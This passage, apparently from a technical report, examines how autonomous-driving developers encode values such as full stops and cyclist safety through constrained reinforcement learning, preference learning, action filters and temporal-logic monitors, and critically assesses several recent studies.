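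Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, and the cost is close to zero most of the time. The program therefore stores past experiences and replays those from which the policy still has the most to learn about reward or risk. Each version of the system trained for 1.5 million steps, or roughly 42 hours of driving, on 1,300 scenarios recorded by Waymo's cars.

Li and Okhrin tested the policies on 75 further scenarios. The baselines included EthicAR without the selective replay, a version without memory of past steps, and one that included the cost in the reward with a fixed weight instead of setting a limit on it. The table gives the average risk for some of them; lower is better.

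| What training did about risk | Risk to the car itself | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the ordinary reward | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Fixed price on everyone's risk | 0.045 | 0.158 |
| Limit of 1.0 on everyone's risk | 0.031 | 0.099 |
| Limit of 0.75 on everyone's risk | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Limit of 0.6 on everyone's risk | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Limit of 0.6 on the car's own risk | 0.041 | 0.099 |

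The strictest limit more than halved the risk to others compared with the fixed price, but the comparison included only one price. A higher price might have done as well, since training with a limit works by finding a suitable price. Setting a limit also doesn't guarantee that the policy meets it. Of the methods trained with a limit of 1.0, including the baselines, only the full version of EthicAR got its cost below the limit in training.

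Protecting others did not seem to make the car's passengers less safe. At the two stricter limits, the ethical version had a lower risk to the car itself than the selfish one, but at a limit of 1.0 its risk was higher (0.031 against 0.025). Li and Okhrin attribute the benefit to interactions in traffic, which makes sense because a collision usually involves both parties, so a car that avoids hitting others also avoids being hit.

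The figures for "others" combine pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles, so an average could fall because the car kept further from lorries, even if it treated cyclists no better. The evidence about cyclists comes from individual scenarios. In one, the car was behind a cyclist on a two-way road with dense traffic in the other lane. The policy with only the ordinary reward and two of the baselines tried to overtake through a very small gap, while EthicAR stayed behind. In another, EthicAR moved slightly left to give a cyclist room, then let a car merge from a side road even though EthicAR had priority. Two of the other policies hit the merging car.

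Giving way like this is considerate in one scenario, but a car that always does it could hold up the traffic behind it. Li and Okhrin report risk and comfort, but not how much time the car lost under the careful policy.

The test also measures risk with the formula used in training. If that formula leaves out close passes, a policy that passes cyclists too closely can score well in both training and testing. Counting collisions and measuring the distance to each cyclist would be a better check. The simulation also assumes reliable sensing and uses recorded paths as predictions, both of which remove much of the uncertainty that makes pedestrians and cyclists hard to protect.

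Other work on reward training has similar gaps. Neither GIGAFLOW nor CaRL has been tested in real cars, and their policies receive a description of the scene instead of camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses simulated images, but it trains the policy with a form of DAgger instead of reinforcement learning. Even moving from one simulator to another can be difficult. The policies from Tartu made no meaningful progress in CARLA at first, because they steered too much or too little. They could drive there only after the researchers randomly varied the strength of the steering and acceleration by up to 10 per cent during training.

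## Learning the reward from human judgements

Some driving values, such as giving way at a line, are hard to write as a reward. Developers can instead infer the reward from how people drive or from how they judge driving.

### Inferring a reward from conduct

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with recorded driving and looks for a reward that would make this driving the best choice. This has an advantage over cloning because a reward can apply in situations that no one recorded. If a developer works out how many seconds a good driver will give up for an extra metre of room, a car can make the same trade-off on a new road.

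Many rewards fit the same driving. Suppose a driver always makes a full stop at signs where stopping delays her by three seconds, and each second of delay loses one point. A penalty of 4 points for rolling through would explain this, but so would a penalty of 40 or 4,000. These penalties lead to different driving only where stopping causes a longer delay. At a junction where a full stop adds 11 seconds, a car with the 4-point penalty rolls through, while a car with either larger penalty stops. If the driver rolls through there in the recordings, her penalty must be between 3 and 11 points.

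Varied recordings therefore narrow the range of rewards that fit, but they may not show why she stopped. A reward that penalises fines and one that penalises danger to pedestrians could both fit the recordings, yet they would lead to different driving on a road without police. Even a reward of zero for everything fits, because every way of driving is then equally good.

Drivers also make mistakes. A common version of the method assumes that people choose better options more often, with odds of e^*d* to 1 when one option is *d* points better. If only 0.5 per cent of drivers stop fully, as Tesla reported, the odds in favour of rolling are 199 to 1, so the method scores rolling 5.3 points higher than stopping. The learned reward then favours the same bad habit that a behaviour clone would copy.

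*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) also points out that inverse reinforcement learning is costly because it needs data from people pursuing the same goal as the machine. Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* that a driving log contains only one trajectory per scene and no information about how good the alternatives were. One way to get that information is to ask people to judge the alternatives.

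### Inferring a reward from comparisons

In preference learning, people look at two trajectories, A and B, and say which is better. The developer then trains a reward model, a network that gives each trajectory a score *R*. The usual link between scores and answers is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*R*_A − *R*_B))

If the scores are equal, the probability that a person prefers A is 50 per cent. If A scores 1 point more, e^−1 is about 0.37, so the probability is 1/1.37, or 73 per cent. If A scores 2 points more, it is 88 per cent.

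Training adjusts the scores until the formula makes the recorded answers as probable as possible. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes this method as common for language models. If 73 out of 100 people would rather see a car cross the line than squeeze past the person unloading a van, crossing scores about 1 point higher. Reinforcement learning then uses these scores as its reward.

Comparisons depend only on the differences between scores, so on their own they can't show that both options are bad. If people compare passing a cyclist at 30 centimetres with passing at 50, they will overwhelmingly choose 50, even though both are too close. The developer therefore also has to include waiting behind the cyclist among the options.

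### The Ethical Decision Head

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) applied preference learning to crashes that braking can't prevent. Their system chooses between keeping course, swerving left and swerving right. They wrote 200 scenarios, each a list of 40 numbers describing things like the car's speed and the pedestrians in each direction, and kept 40 of the scenarios for testing. Two people from a college population, with no training in moral theory, compared pairs of trajectories and picked the one they found more ethically appropriate. The researchers combined the reward learned from these answers, weighted 0.7, with a written safety reward, weighted 0.3.

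The researchers scored the policy against a "utilitarian" label, the action that minimises pedestrian casualties. The policy trained with human feedback matched this label in 42.5 per cent of test scenarios. When they removed the feedback and trained on a written reward, accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent. They conclude that the two raters favoured self-sacrifice over minimising casualties, and that a policy trained with human feedback learns ethics "as humans live it".

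But the two percentages aren't comparable. The first is 17 out of 40, which is compatible with a true rate from about 29 to 58 per cent. The second is the highest point on a training curve. It can't be a share of 40 scenarios, since 36 correct answers make 90 per cent and 37 make 92.5. The policy trained with human feedback never swerved left, although that is the correct label in 100 of the 200 scenarios. A program that always swerved left would score 50 per cent across the full set.

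Overfitting could explain this without any appeal to ethics. A reward model overfits when it learns quirks of the few answers it has seen and then scores other cases inaccurately. Over two million training steps, the policy encountered each of the 160 training scenarios about 12,500 times on average, which gave it ample opportunity to exploit an error in the learned reward. One of the paper's captions attributes the falling performance to overfitting to "human preference noise".

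The details also fit the moral explanation poorly. The label counts only pedestrians, so a car that sacrifices its passengers to save pedestrians should usually match it. Mbrice and colleagues also suggest that the raters disliked causing harm by acting, but that would count against swerving in either direction, and the policy did swerve right. Unless left and right differed systematically in the scenarios, it's hard to see what moral view would produce this pattern.

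It would be fairly simple to test whether the reward model predicts new answers from the same two raters. If it does, it has learned something about their preferences. The paper doesn't report such a test, the number of comparisons, or how often the raters chose self-sacrifice. Until someone runs this test, overfitting seems the more likely explanation.

Even if the test succeeded, we would learn about only two people, as the researchers acknowledge. They also kept no statistics on agreement among the people who applied the labelling rules. Each scenario is a single choice, so the policy can't learn to slow down earlier and avoid the dilemma. In a separate "Kantian" condition, the correct answer was always to keep course. The policy learned this, but the researchers rightly treat the result only as a check that the training worked, because a program that always kept course, whatever its input,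 would do equally well.

### What people endorse and what they would buy

Even a reward model that learns people's answers accurately depends on which question they were asked. For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015, published in *Science* in 2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan surveyed Americans online about cars that might have to sacrifice their passengers. In one survey, 76 per cent thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger when this would save only one pedestrian.

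A third survey asked people to imagine riding with a family member. On a scale up to 100, their median likelihood of buying a car that minimised casualties was 19, compared with 50 for one that put its passengers first. They still rated sacrificing the passengers to save more people as moral.

The learned reward will therefore favour the ten pedestrians if the developer asks people "Which is more moral?" and the passenger if the developer asks "Which would you buy?" Ratings from a robotaxi's customers are probably closer to answers to the second question, and they leave out the pedestrians' views. The first question seems better for learning a value about sharing risk, because it asks people to consider everyone involved.

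Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a law requiring cars to minimise casualties could backfire by delaying the adoption of safer vehicles. In their last survey, respondents' median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 21 with such a law and 59 without it. But they were answering in 2015 about a hypothetical product and crashes whose outcomes were certain, whereas a planner usually has to compare small risks.

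### Judgements of ordinary driving

Veljko Dubljević's group at North Carolina State University studies more ordinary situations. In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) asked 274 people with advanced philosophy degrees to rate the moral acceptability of short written stories on a scale of 1 to 10. In one story, a parent driving a child to school comes to a yellow light. Versions of the story differ in whether the parent is caring or abusive, whether the parent stops or speeds up, and whether the child arrives on time or misses school because of a minor accident.

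On average, obeying the rule added 2.73 points and a good outcome added 1.08. The philosophers' preferred moral theories made no measurable difference. In AlphaGalileo's *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions*, Dubljević says that the findings can be generalised and that the technique has great potential for training AI.

A later study by the same group, *Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026), gives reason for caution because ratings differed between text and video. In the first experiment, 457 ethicists either read slightly adapted versions of the stories or watched them as animated videos. Those who watched the videos rated obeying the rules higher than breaking them (4.94 to 3.28), while those who read the text rated breaking them higher (5.17 to 3.79). In a second experiment, 146 students who watched immersive videos rated obeying the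 rules about 0.9 points higher than breaking them.

The researchers have no compelling explanation for the reversal, but they suggest that readers may have seen an offence such as passing a stop sign as a mere breach of convention. A reward trained on the written answers could teach a car to ignore stop signs, while one trained on the videos could teach it to stop. Video seems the better guide because it is closer to what people see on the road, but the developer still has to choose between them.

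The ratings also reflect things that a car's reward should leave out. The driver's character mattered most to the ethicists (5.49 for good drivers against 3.10 for bad ones), but traits such as being an abusive parent don't apply to a robotaxi. A robotaxi can still drive aggressively or courteously, and Cecchini and colleagues suggest using that instead. Crashes also lowered some ratings, but the reward for a decision should reflect the risk at the time. Otherwise, the car will learn that speeding up at a yellow light is fine whenever nothing goes wrong.

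### Human ratings of driving plans

Some researchers now have people rate trajectories directly. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo dataset of 4,021 rare and difficult driving scenes. For 479 of them, Waymo has published the scores from 0 to 10 that trained raters gave to three possible five-second trajectories. Raters start at 10 and deduct 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They can deduct more if a trajectory has several faults.

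Waymo's instructions therefore contain many of the values. The basic deduction for breaking the law is the same as for braking unnecessarily and being inefficient. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, cautions that such labels depend on the instructions to raters and on how the scenario is framed.

A new plan earns the same score as a rated trajectory if it is close enough to it after three and five seconds. At five seconds, the plan can be up to 7.2 metres ahead or behind at higher speeds, and 3.6 metres at the lowest speeds. If a rated trajectory reaches a stop line after three seconds and stays there for two, a plan that reaches the line at the same moment but rolls on at 1.3 metres per second ends up 2.6 metres ahead and earns the same score. At higher speeds, a plan can also pass a metre closer to a cyclist than the rated trajectory without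 losing any points.

*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used these ratings as a reward. The team, which includes researchers from the carmaker Li Auto, first trained a network on recorded driving to propose eight kinds of manoeuvre, such as changing lanes or slowing down. For each of 338 scenes, the network then generated two trajectories of each kind. Further training made the network more likely to generate the trajectories that scored above the scene's average.

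On 100 other scenes, the average score rose from 7.696 to 8.211. The recorded drives score 8.13, although this figure seems to cover all the rated scenes, not just those 100. The result is promising because a policy that only copies recorded drivers has no information about when an alternative would have been better.

But much of the improvement didn't carry over to new scenes. The score rose by 1.26 points across all 438 scenes, including those used for training, but by 0.515 on the 100 held-out scenes. The team also used the held-out score to choose the best version, which makes it somewhat optimistic. And the average doesn't show which faults became rarer, so the car could be doing less unnecessary braking but breaking the law as much as before.

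Lu and colleagues also found that a plan could swerve between the two checkpoints without losing points. They added checks after one, two and four seconds during training, but the final test still uses only the original two.

People can also judge whether a written rule should apply. For NVIDIA's *DriveJudge* project, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 33,577 two-second windows from drives in which human drivers had scored badly on written rules. Human annotators considered about 85 per cent of the windows reasonable. In a test on 1,083 windows, a standard rule-based score ranked a reasonable window above an unreasonable one about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 79 per cent for NVIDIA's system. The system uses a model trained on the human labels to decide which rules matter in the scene, and ordinary code to make the measurements. For example, it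 can ignore lane-keeping when a car moves round an obstacle.

The comparison is biased against the written rules, because the team deliberately looked for drives that the rules scored low. Still, it makes sense to divide the work between people and code, because people are good at recognising exceptions and code is better at measuring whether a car left a gap of 1.5 metres or 1.2.

### Whose judgements count

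In a second test, Sun and colleagues had the system pick the better of two trajectories, leaving out pairs without a clear preference. This makes the test cleaner, but it may also leave out pairs on which people's values conflict. *Hidden Consensus* (2026), a paper on language models, points out that disagreement can come from different values as well as from mistakes, and that the usual method fits one reward to everyone's pooled answers.

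Pooling judgements favours whichever group supplies more raters. Suppose 90 people who only drive and 10 people who cycle compare passing a cyclist at one metre with waiting behind. If 60 per cent of the drivers and 10 per cent of the cyclists prefer to pass, passing wins by 55 votes to 45. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives passing a reward only 0.2 points higher than waiting, but a policy that maximises reward will pass every time. If the two groups count equally, support for passing falls to 35 per cent and the car waits.

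The answers alone don't determine which weighting the developer should use. There is a good case for giving cyclists more than 10 per cent of the weight, since they bear most of the risk. But if only cyclists' answers counted, the car might hold up a bus full of people for several minutes to avoid a very small risk.

Averaging can also hide strong preferences. The formula gives all three options the same score when it is fitted to Ana, Ben and Cem's votes on the slow cyclist, where every option lost to another. The car would then treat waiting, squeezing past and passing wide as equally good, even though none of the three voters believes this.

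Not all disagreement reflects a considered view, however. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), also about language models, argues that inconsistent answers sometimes mean that people have no stable preference. A developer could test for this by showing raters the same pair of trajectories again a week later. If two raters give opposite answers both times, they probably disagree about values, whereas a rater who switches may not care much either way.

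*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends publishing each person's answers so that others can study where disagreement comes from. Waymo's dataset has one score per trajectory, so outsiders can't tell whether a second rater would have agreed.

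## Combining learned driving with written limits

Developers can combine methods in one car. They can clone human driving, correct it with a reward, and add written code that blocks any remaining mistakes. They can also write the goals or reasons by hand and let a network learn how to act on them.

### Imitation with a reward

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, describe an early large-scale combination from Waymo. They used more than 100,000 miles of recorded driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments, and trained a policy to maximise:

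E[ Σ γᵗ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ] + λ E[ log π(*a* | *s*) ]

The first part of the objective is the expected return from reinforcement learning. The second is the negative of the cloning loss, weighted by λ. Both parts guide the policy in situations the recordings cover. In other situations, the reward provides most of the guidance, so the combination should help most in rare and dangerous scenes.

The reward only penalised coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. The policy had to learn everything else, including traffic law, from the recordings.

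To find difficult scenes, the team trained a classifier to predict which segments would end in a collision or near miss if one of Waymo's planners drove them in simulation. The table shows how often each policy, trained on the hardest 10 per cent of scenes, hit something or left the road. Route progress is the distance the policy covered as a share of the human driver's distance.

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Route progress, all scenes |
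|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation while driving in simulation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, the combination had 38 per cent fewer failures than the better of the two imitation methods, which is the paper's headline result, and 55 per cent fewer than plain cloning. Across all scenes it did no better than the stronger imitation method, and the car covered less ground, so some of its safety may come from driving more slowly. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without making the car much less safe.

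They also sorted 80 failures by type, 40 from the combination and 40 from the stronger imitation method. The combination left the road twice and imitation eight times, but seven of the combination's failures involved straying into another lane, compared with none for imitation. The sample is small, but the result makes sense because the reward penalised closeness to vehicles and road edges and had no term for lanes. Rewarding one driving value can weaken another that the car learned only from recordings.

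In another 15 of the combination's failures, a vehicle replaying its recorded path drove into the car. A real driver might have braked, so the simulation is to blame for some of these collisions. *PerlAD* (2026) addresses this problem by training with simulated traffic that reacts to the car, and its policy drove better as the share of scenes with reactive traffic increased.

### Joint training or fine-tuning

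The Waymo reward would do nothing for stop signs. Suppose the team added a bonus for a full stop, in a city where 0.5 per cent of drivers make one. If we treat the stop as a single choice, the policy picks the probability of stopping, *q*, that maximises:

bonus × *q* + λ[0.005 log *q* + 0.995 log(1 − *q*)]

The bonus has to be about 2λ for the car to stop half the time, about 100λ for it to stop 99 per cent of the time, and about 1,000λ for 99.9 per cent. It has to grow this much because the imitation part keeps penalising the policy for making the recorded rolls improbable.

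Many newer systems clone first and then fine-tune with a reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the clone. The penalty is usually a weight β multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. With this penalty, a bonus for stopping fully multiplies the odds of a full stop by e^(bonus/β). Raising the share of full stops from 0.5 to 99 per cent takes a bonus of 9.9β, and raising it to 99.9 per cent takes only 12.2β. Fine-tuning after cloning seems much the better choice for a value that most recorded drivers ignore. It still needs enough simulated driving for the clone to make some full stops, because training can't reward stops that never occur.

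*AXE* (2026), an entry in a simulated driving challenge, used this order. Its developers froze a clone with 48.3 million parameters, added 0.54 million new ones and trained only those, with β set to 0.02. At that value, a bonus of about 0.2 points would be enough to produce full stops at 99 per cent of signs. But the planner's training labels don't include the state of traffic lights, and the developers warn that it can drive through a red one. It also chooses from 8,192 fixed trajectories taken from recorded driving. If few recorded drivers stopped at the line, the set may not include a trajectory that stops there.

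Other recent work reports gains in safety, mostly in simulation. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports fewer collisions after Xiaomi fine-tuned a policy inside a learned simulator. Xiaomi seems to have tested the policy in the same kind of simulator, so an error in how simulated pedestrians move could affect both the training and the test results.

*OPTED* (2026) cautions that nobody has yet shown that this kind of reinforcement learning is practical for end-to-end systems at the scale needed for superhuman driving. It instead trains a teacher with rewards in a fast simulator without camera images. The end-to-end policy then drives in a slower simulator with images, and the teacher labels what the policy should have done, much as in DAgger. Some of the driving value in the reward could be lost when the policy learns it through the teacher, because the teacher has a detailed map and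 the policy may not. If the teacher stops for a sign that a tree hides from the camera, the policy gets a correct label, but its images don't show the reason for it.

A written reward isn't always the best way to correct a car's driving. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) compared predefined collision-avoidance objectives with recordings of people taking over from the car. In difficult simulated scenarios, simply imitating the takeovers raised the success rate to 75 per cent, against 72 per cent for the written objectives. The written objectives did slightly better only when the car met oncoming traffic. A takeover shows that someone disagreed with the car's driving at a particular moment, so takeovers may cover situations that no one thought to write into a reward.

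### One cycle of an action filter

An action filter checks every action that a learned policy proposes and replaces any that breaks a written condition. Researchers often call it a shield. For a stop sign, the condition could be that until the car has made its stop, it must always be able to stop before the line by braking at 4 m/s². At 10 metres per second, it needs 12.5 metres to do so. If the filter runs ten times a second, one cycle might go like this:

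1. **Propose:** With 13 metres left, the policy proposes to hold its speed for the next tenth of a second.
2. **Check:** That would leave 12 metres, which is less than the 12.5 metres the car needs.
3. **Reject:** The filter discards the proposed action.
4. **Fall back:** The car brakes at 4 m/s² and stops half a metre before the line.

The filter accepts an action only if the car can still stop afterwards, so whenever it rejects one, it can still fall back on braking. If the car had room to stop when it detected the sign, it will therefore never cross the line without stopping, even if the policy is badly trained.

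The guarantee depends on the same assumptions about sensing as the state machine's proof, and the car must also achieve the braking rate used in the filter's calculations. If a wet road limits braking to 3 m/s², the car in the example crosses the line at about 17 km/h. Engineers can use a lower rate in the calculations, but the filter will then intervene earlier and more often. The fallback must also be safe, and sudden braking may not be if a lorry is close behind.

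A filter can guarantee only certain kinds of value. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, distinguishes properties requiring that something bad never happens from those requiring that something good eventually happens. "Never cross the line before stopping" is the first kind, and a filter can enforce it by checking each action. A filter can't enforce the second kind, such as "let a waiting driver merge eventually", because the car could always let someone in later, so no single action breaks the rule.

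The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes systems in which the policy generates several candidate plans and a separate program, a verifier, picks the best. The verifier can't pick a plan that the policy never generates. A clone that stops fully 0.5 per cent of the time would have to generate about 920 plans for a 99 per cent chance that at least one contains a full stop. A filter with its own braking manoeuvre can stop the car even if none of the policy's plans contains a full stop.

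Filters have reduced collisions in tests, though by very different amounts. *Scenario-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving Decision Making* (2025) reports that SafetyNet, a system that added a fallback trajectory to a learned planner, had 95 per cent fewer collisions than learned planners alone. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) reports a smaller gain from a layer that refines a learned planner's trajectories and checks whether the car would overlap anything. On 220 simulated routes, collisions fell from 117 to 97. The car also travelled further, so the rate per kilometre fell by 31 per cent. The 97 remaining collisions show that the layer does not guarantee safety.

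### Blindness, freezing and reliance

A filter that shares the planner's perception can miss whatever the planner misses. In *AXE*, the filter checks candidate trajectories against the model's front-view perception. If the model fails to detect a cyclist, the planner may choose a path through her and the filter will approve it. The filter also has no rear view, so it can miss vehicles behind the car.

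A filter can also freeze the car when every way forward breaks a rule, as hard constraints did behind the unloading van. The car may freeze even when a permitted route exists. Dargasz trained a simulated agent to deliver a package across a river with two bridges, one of which a person was blocking. The agent learned to take the shorter route over the blocked bridge. When a shield added after training stopped it from pushing the person off, it kept trying the same bridge and reached its destination in none of 1,000 runs. When trained with the shield on, it took the other bridge and arrived every time. A robotaxi could fail the same way if its developers banned a manoeuvre after training and the policy had never learned another way round.

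*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* reports a trade-off between progress and safety. When the researchers removed the term that rewards progress, the car moved much less and had fewer collisions, even per kilometre. When they instead removed the overlap check, collisions rose from 10 to 17 on 36 routes, while the distance driven hardly changed.

A policy trained with the filter switched on may never learn to stop by itself, because if the filter always brakes in time, the policy gets the same reward whether or not it brakes itself. Suppose a policy trained without a filter fails to stop at one stop sign in 100, and the filter independently fails at one in 1,000. Used together, they both fail at one sign in 100,000. If the policy never stops by itself, the car fails to stop at one sign in 1,000, a hundred times as often.

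In *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework*, Aksjonov and Kyrki (2022) address this problem by running a learned controller and a written safety controller in parallel, with written logic selecting which one acts. The learned controller loses reward whenever the safety controller has to step in. The policy can therefore train with the safety controller active, as Dargasz's result suggests it should, while the penalty discourages it from triggering interventions. They tested the system in a simulated left turn across the path of one oncoming car, whose position and speed were given to the software. This is a much easier problem than a busy junction. If the penalty is too small, the policy may still approach every stop line too fast and rely on the safety controller to brake.

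### Written goals for a learned system

Gros and colleagues want the written part of the system to plan the car's path as well as block actions. In their hybrid design, a learned layer recognises objects and predicts how they will move. A symbolic layer then uses explicit facts and rules to plan the path. This layer includes an "ethical goal function", a written formula that scores harm. Developers would be responsible for how well the car solves problems, and regulators for its goals.

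Planners such as Geisslinger's already combine learned prediction with a written cost function. Gros and colleagues mainly add a way to decide what that function should contain, which they call augmented utilitarianism. Under this approach, harm depends on the outcome, who acts, what they do and how others experience it. For instance, passing a cyclist at 40 centimetres could count as harm because it frightens her, even if the vehicle doesn't touch her.

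The proposed starting list is physical damage, psychological damage, moral responsibility, legality and damage to the vehicle. Members of the public would rank these in high-risk and low-risk scenarios, explain their choices and add anything missing. Regulators would check the result against the law, and the process would repeat as society's values changed.

This is a sensible way to find out what a cost function omits, but a ranking doesn't supply the weights. Setting them would also require participants to answer trade-off questions, such as how long a car should wait behind a van before crossing a solid line.

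Gros and colleagues also leave one of their own objections to deep learning unanswered. They warn that a system trained mostly on white people may be worse at detecting people with darker skin. In their hybrid, a learned layer still detects people, so a goal function that values everyone equally can't protect a pedestrian whom that layer misses.

The hybrid is so far only a proposal, since Gros and colleagues didn't build or test a driving system. They cite a trajectory planner by van der Ploeg and colleagues that judges risk with a knowledge graph, a store of explicit facts about objects and how they relate. The planner ran in real time in 309 simulated variations of four scenarios. These simulations support the claim that a planner can use written context, but they didn't test the ethical goal function.

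### Reasons that a judge can correct

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposes giving a reinforcement learning agent a set of reasons, each linking a fact to a duty. Dargasz built a version of this agent with two reasons and tested it on simulated bridges. A person on the bridge gave the agent a duty not to push them off, and a person in the water gave it a duty to rescue them.

At each step, the program finds the reasons that apply and, if two duties conflict, drops the lower-ranked one. It enforces a prohibition with a shield that blocks the ordinary policy from taking forbidden actions. If the duty is to do something, such as rescue someone, the program switches control to a network trained for that task. When the agent acts wrongly, a "moral judge" names the duty it neglected and the fact that gave rise to that duty. The program adds this reason and ranks it above the ones the agent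 was following.

A judge might tell a car, "You should have stayed, because the school bus was loading." The program would then rank staying above making way for other vehicles, which is the priority Waymo had to restore in its 2025 recall. Anyone could read the new rule, but they would have to guess what a policy had learned from a new reward or demonstration. However, the ranking ignores circumstances. If a judge once corrects a car for blocking an ambulance at a red light on an empty road, the resulting priority could later send the car into a busy junction.

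In the main test, someone fell into the water in 631 of 1,000 runs, and the agent rescued them every time. It also pushed people off the bridge 44 times, always on its way to a rescue, because the judge had trained it to prioritise rescue. A second agent, trained on a weighted reward, completed its rescues without pushing anyone. It had learned to wait one step for the person on the bridge to move, which still left enough time for the rescue.

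Dargasz defends the strict ranking on the assumption that the judge can't know how long someone will stay afloat. That assumption is reasonable for the judge, but the comparison still shows that a strict ranking can fail one duty when a tiny delay would satisfy both. The weighted agent, however, learned where the person always fell in and waited there, which would be useless on a new map. The weight it needed also varied, from 0.53 when every run began at the usual starting point to 3.56 when the agent had to act well from any position.

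Correct reasoning didn't always lead to the expected behaviour either. The judge wanted the agent to stay off the bridge while anyone was on it. The shield's training reward penalised only pushing, so the agent walked onto the bridge and stopped just short of the person. A car could likewise recognise a child by the road as a reason to take care, yet pass her at full speed because its training penalised only hitting her. The shield also relied on a trained network's estimate of risk, so it did not provide the kind of proof that written braking conditions can.

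### NVIDIA and Aurora

NVIDIA says that the end-to-end and classical stacks in the Mercedes-Benz CLA provide redundancy in sensing, planning and execution, and its product page describes the classical stack as having its own perception. This should make the system less prone to the problem described in *AXE*, because the classical stack may detect a cyclist that the end-to-end network misses.

Using two stacks helps less if they fail in the same situations. If each misses one cyclist in 1,000, and a tenth of those misses happen because low sun blinds both, then both miss the same cyclist at least once in 10,000.

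Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, builds written traffic rules into how its software chooses what to do. Aurora's *AI Alignment* describes a "Proposer-Ranker" design, in which the system proposes a broad set of possible behaviours and then ranks them. In a companion post on "Verifiable AI", Aurora treats the clear rules of the road as invariants that every driver must obey, but accepts that the traffic code doesn't cover questions such as how quickly to slow down after another vehicle cuts in.

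This division seems to work well for stop signs, where the law is clear and most recorded drivers break it. But the car still depends on a trained network for exceptions such as a police officer's hand signals. Waymo interprets these exceptions with a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. The model is too slow to control the car directly, so it supplies hints to the faster driving system.

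### The case for a single network

Supporters of a single network argue that every written description of a scene leaves something out, as in Elluswamy's puddle example. Waymo partly agrees. It found that a system of many small modules became impossible to maintain at scale, and it prefers to learn what matters from data rather than rely on "brittle human priors".

Filters can also cause harm by rejecting safe plans. Suppose a network proposes a dangerous plan once in 100,000 times, and the filter rejects all of these but also one in 10,000 safe plans. About ten in every eleven interventions are then mistakes. If the fallback is hard braking, each mistake endangers anyone driving behind. As networks improve, dangerous plans become rarer, so a larger share of an unchanged filter's interventions will be mistakes.

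Waymo replies that it is hard to understand how a pure end-to-end system reaches a decision, and its head of onboard software told Axios that such systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. He gave no figures to support this. Axios also points out that the standards Waymo wants others to adopt favour Waymo because of its long head start, and that rapid progress in AI could still prove the company wrong.

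Aurora goes further and predicts that any system sold as end-to-end either isn't end-to-end or won't be in practice. Aurora is a competitor, but Tesla's European software gives the prediction some support, because the software has a written maximum speed and a setting that regulators could cap.

The reply is stronger for values that someone can state as a measurable condition. Engineers can add a filter for stop signs without splitting the driving network into modules, because the filter checks the network's trajectory just before the car follows it. They can also measure false alarms and reduce them, for example by making the fallback gentler when there is time.

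But the checker has to be easier to verify than the network it checks. Waymo's validation layer is also AI-based, so Waymo's objection to black boxes may apply to parts of its own safeguard. A learned checker can still catch many errors, especially if developers train it separately, but engineers would have to estimate its reliability from tests instead of deriving it from a written rule.

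## Testing whether the car holds the value

Testers can judge whether a car holds a value only from how it drives, because design documents show only where developers tried to put the value. A tester turns the value specification into a monitor, chooses scenarios, runs the car through them and traces each violation to its source. The tester repeats this work after every software update.

### A monitor for the stop sign

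A monitor is a program that reads the recording of a drive and marks a value as kept or broken. For a stop sign it needs the car's speed *v*, in metres per second, and the distance *x* from the front of the car to the line, in metres. This distance is positive before the line and negative after it. The specification used so far requires the car to stay below 0.1 metres per second for a full second, within 2 metres of the line, before its front crosses. In signal temporal logic, the monitor checks this condition from the moment the car comes within 60 metres of the line:

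(*x* > 0) W □[0,1] (*v* < 0.1 ∧ 0 < *x* ≤ 2)

The symbol □[0,1] means "at every moment of the next second", and ∧ means "and". *A* W *B* means that *A* holds until *B* becomes true, or for the whole recording if *B* never does. The front of the car must therefore stay behind the line until the car has begun a valid one-second stop. W is a weak "until". The ordinary "until" also requires the stop to happen eventually, so the monitor would mark a drive as breaking the rule if the recording ended while the car was still in a queue.

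Before trusting the monitor, the tester should run it on recordings with known answers. The monitor should reject a roll at 1.3 metres per second, a stop 3 metres short of the line and a stop of 0.8 seconds.

The monitor also needs its own list of stop signs. Suppose a route has 1,000 signs, and the car misses ten and stops at the rest. A monitor that starts only when the car detects a sign would report 990 stops out of 990.

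Some violations are justified, such as when a police officer waves the car through. The monitor can mark these drives for human review, as long as the tester reports how many there were and how the reviewers decided.

### Choosing the scenarios

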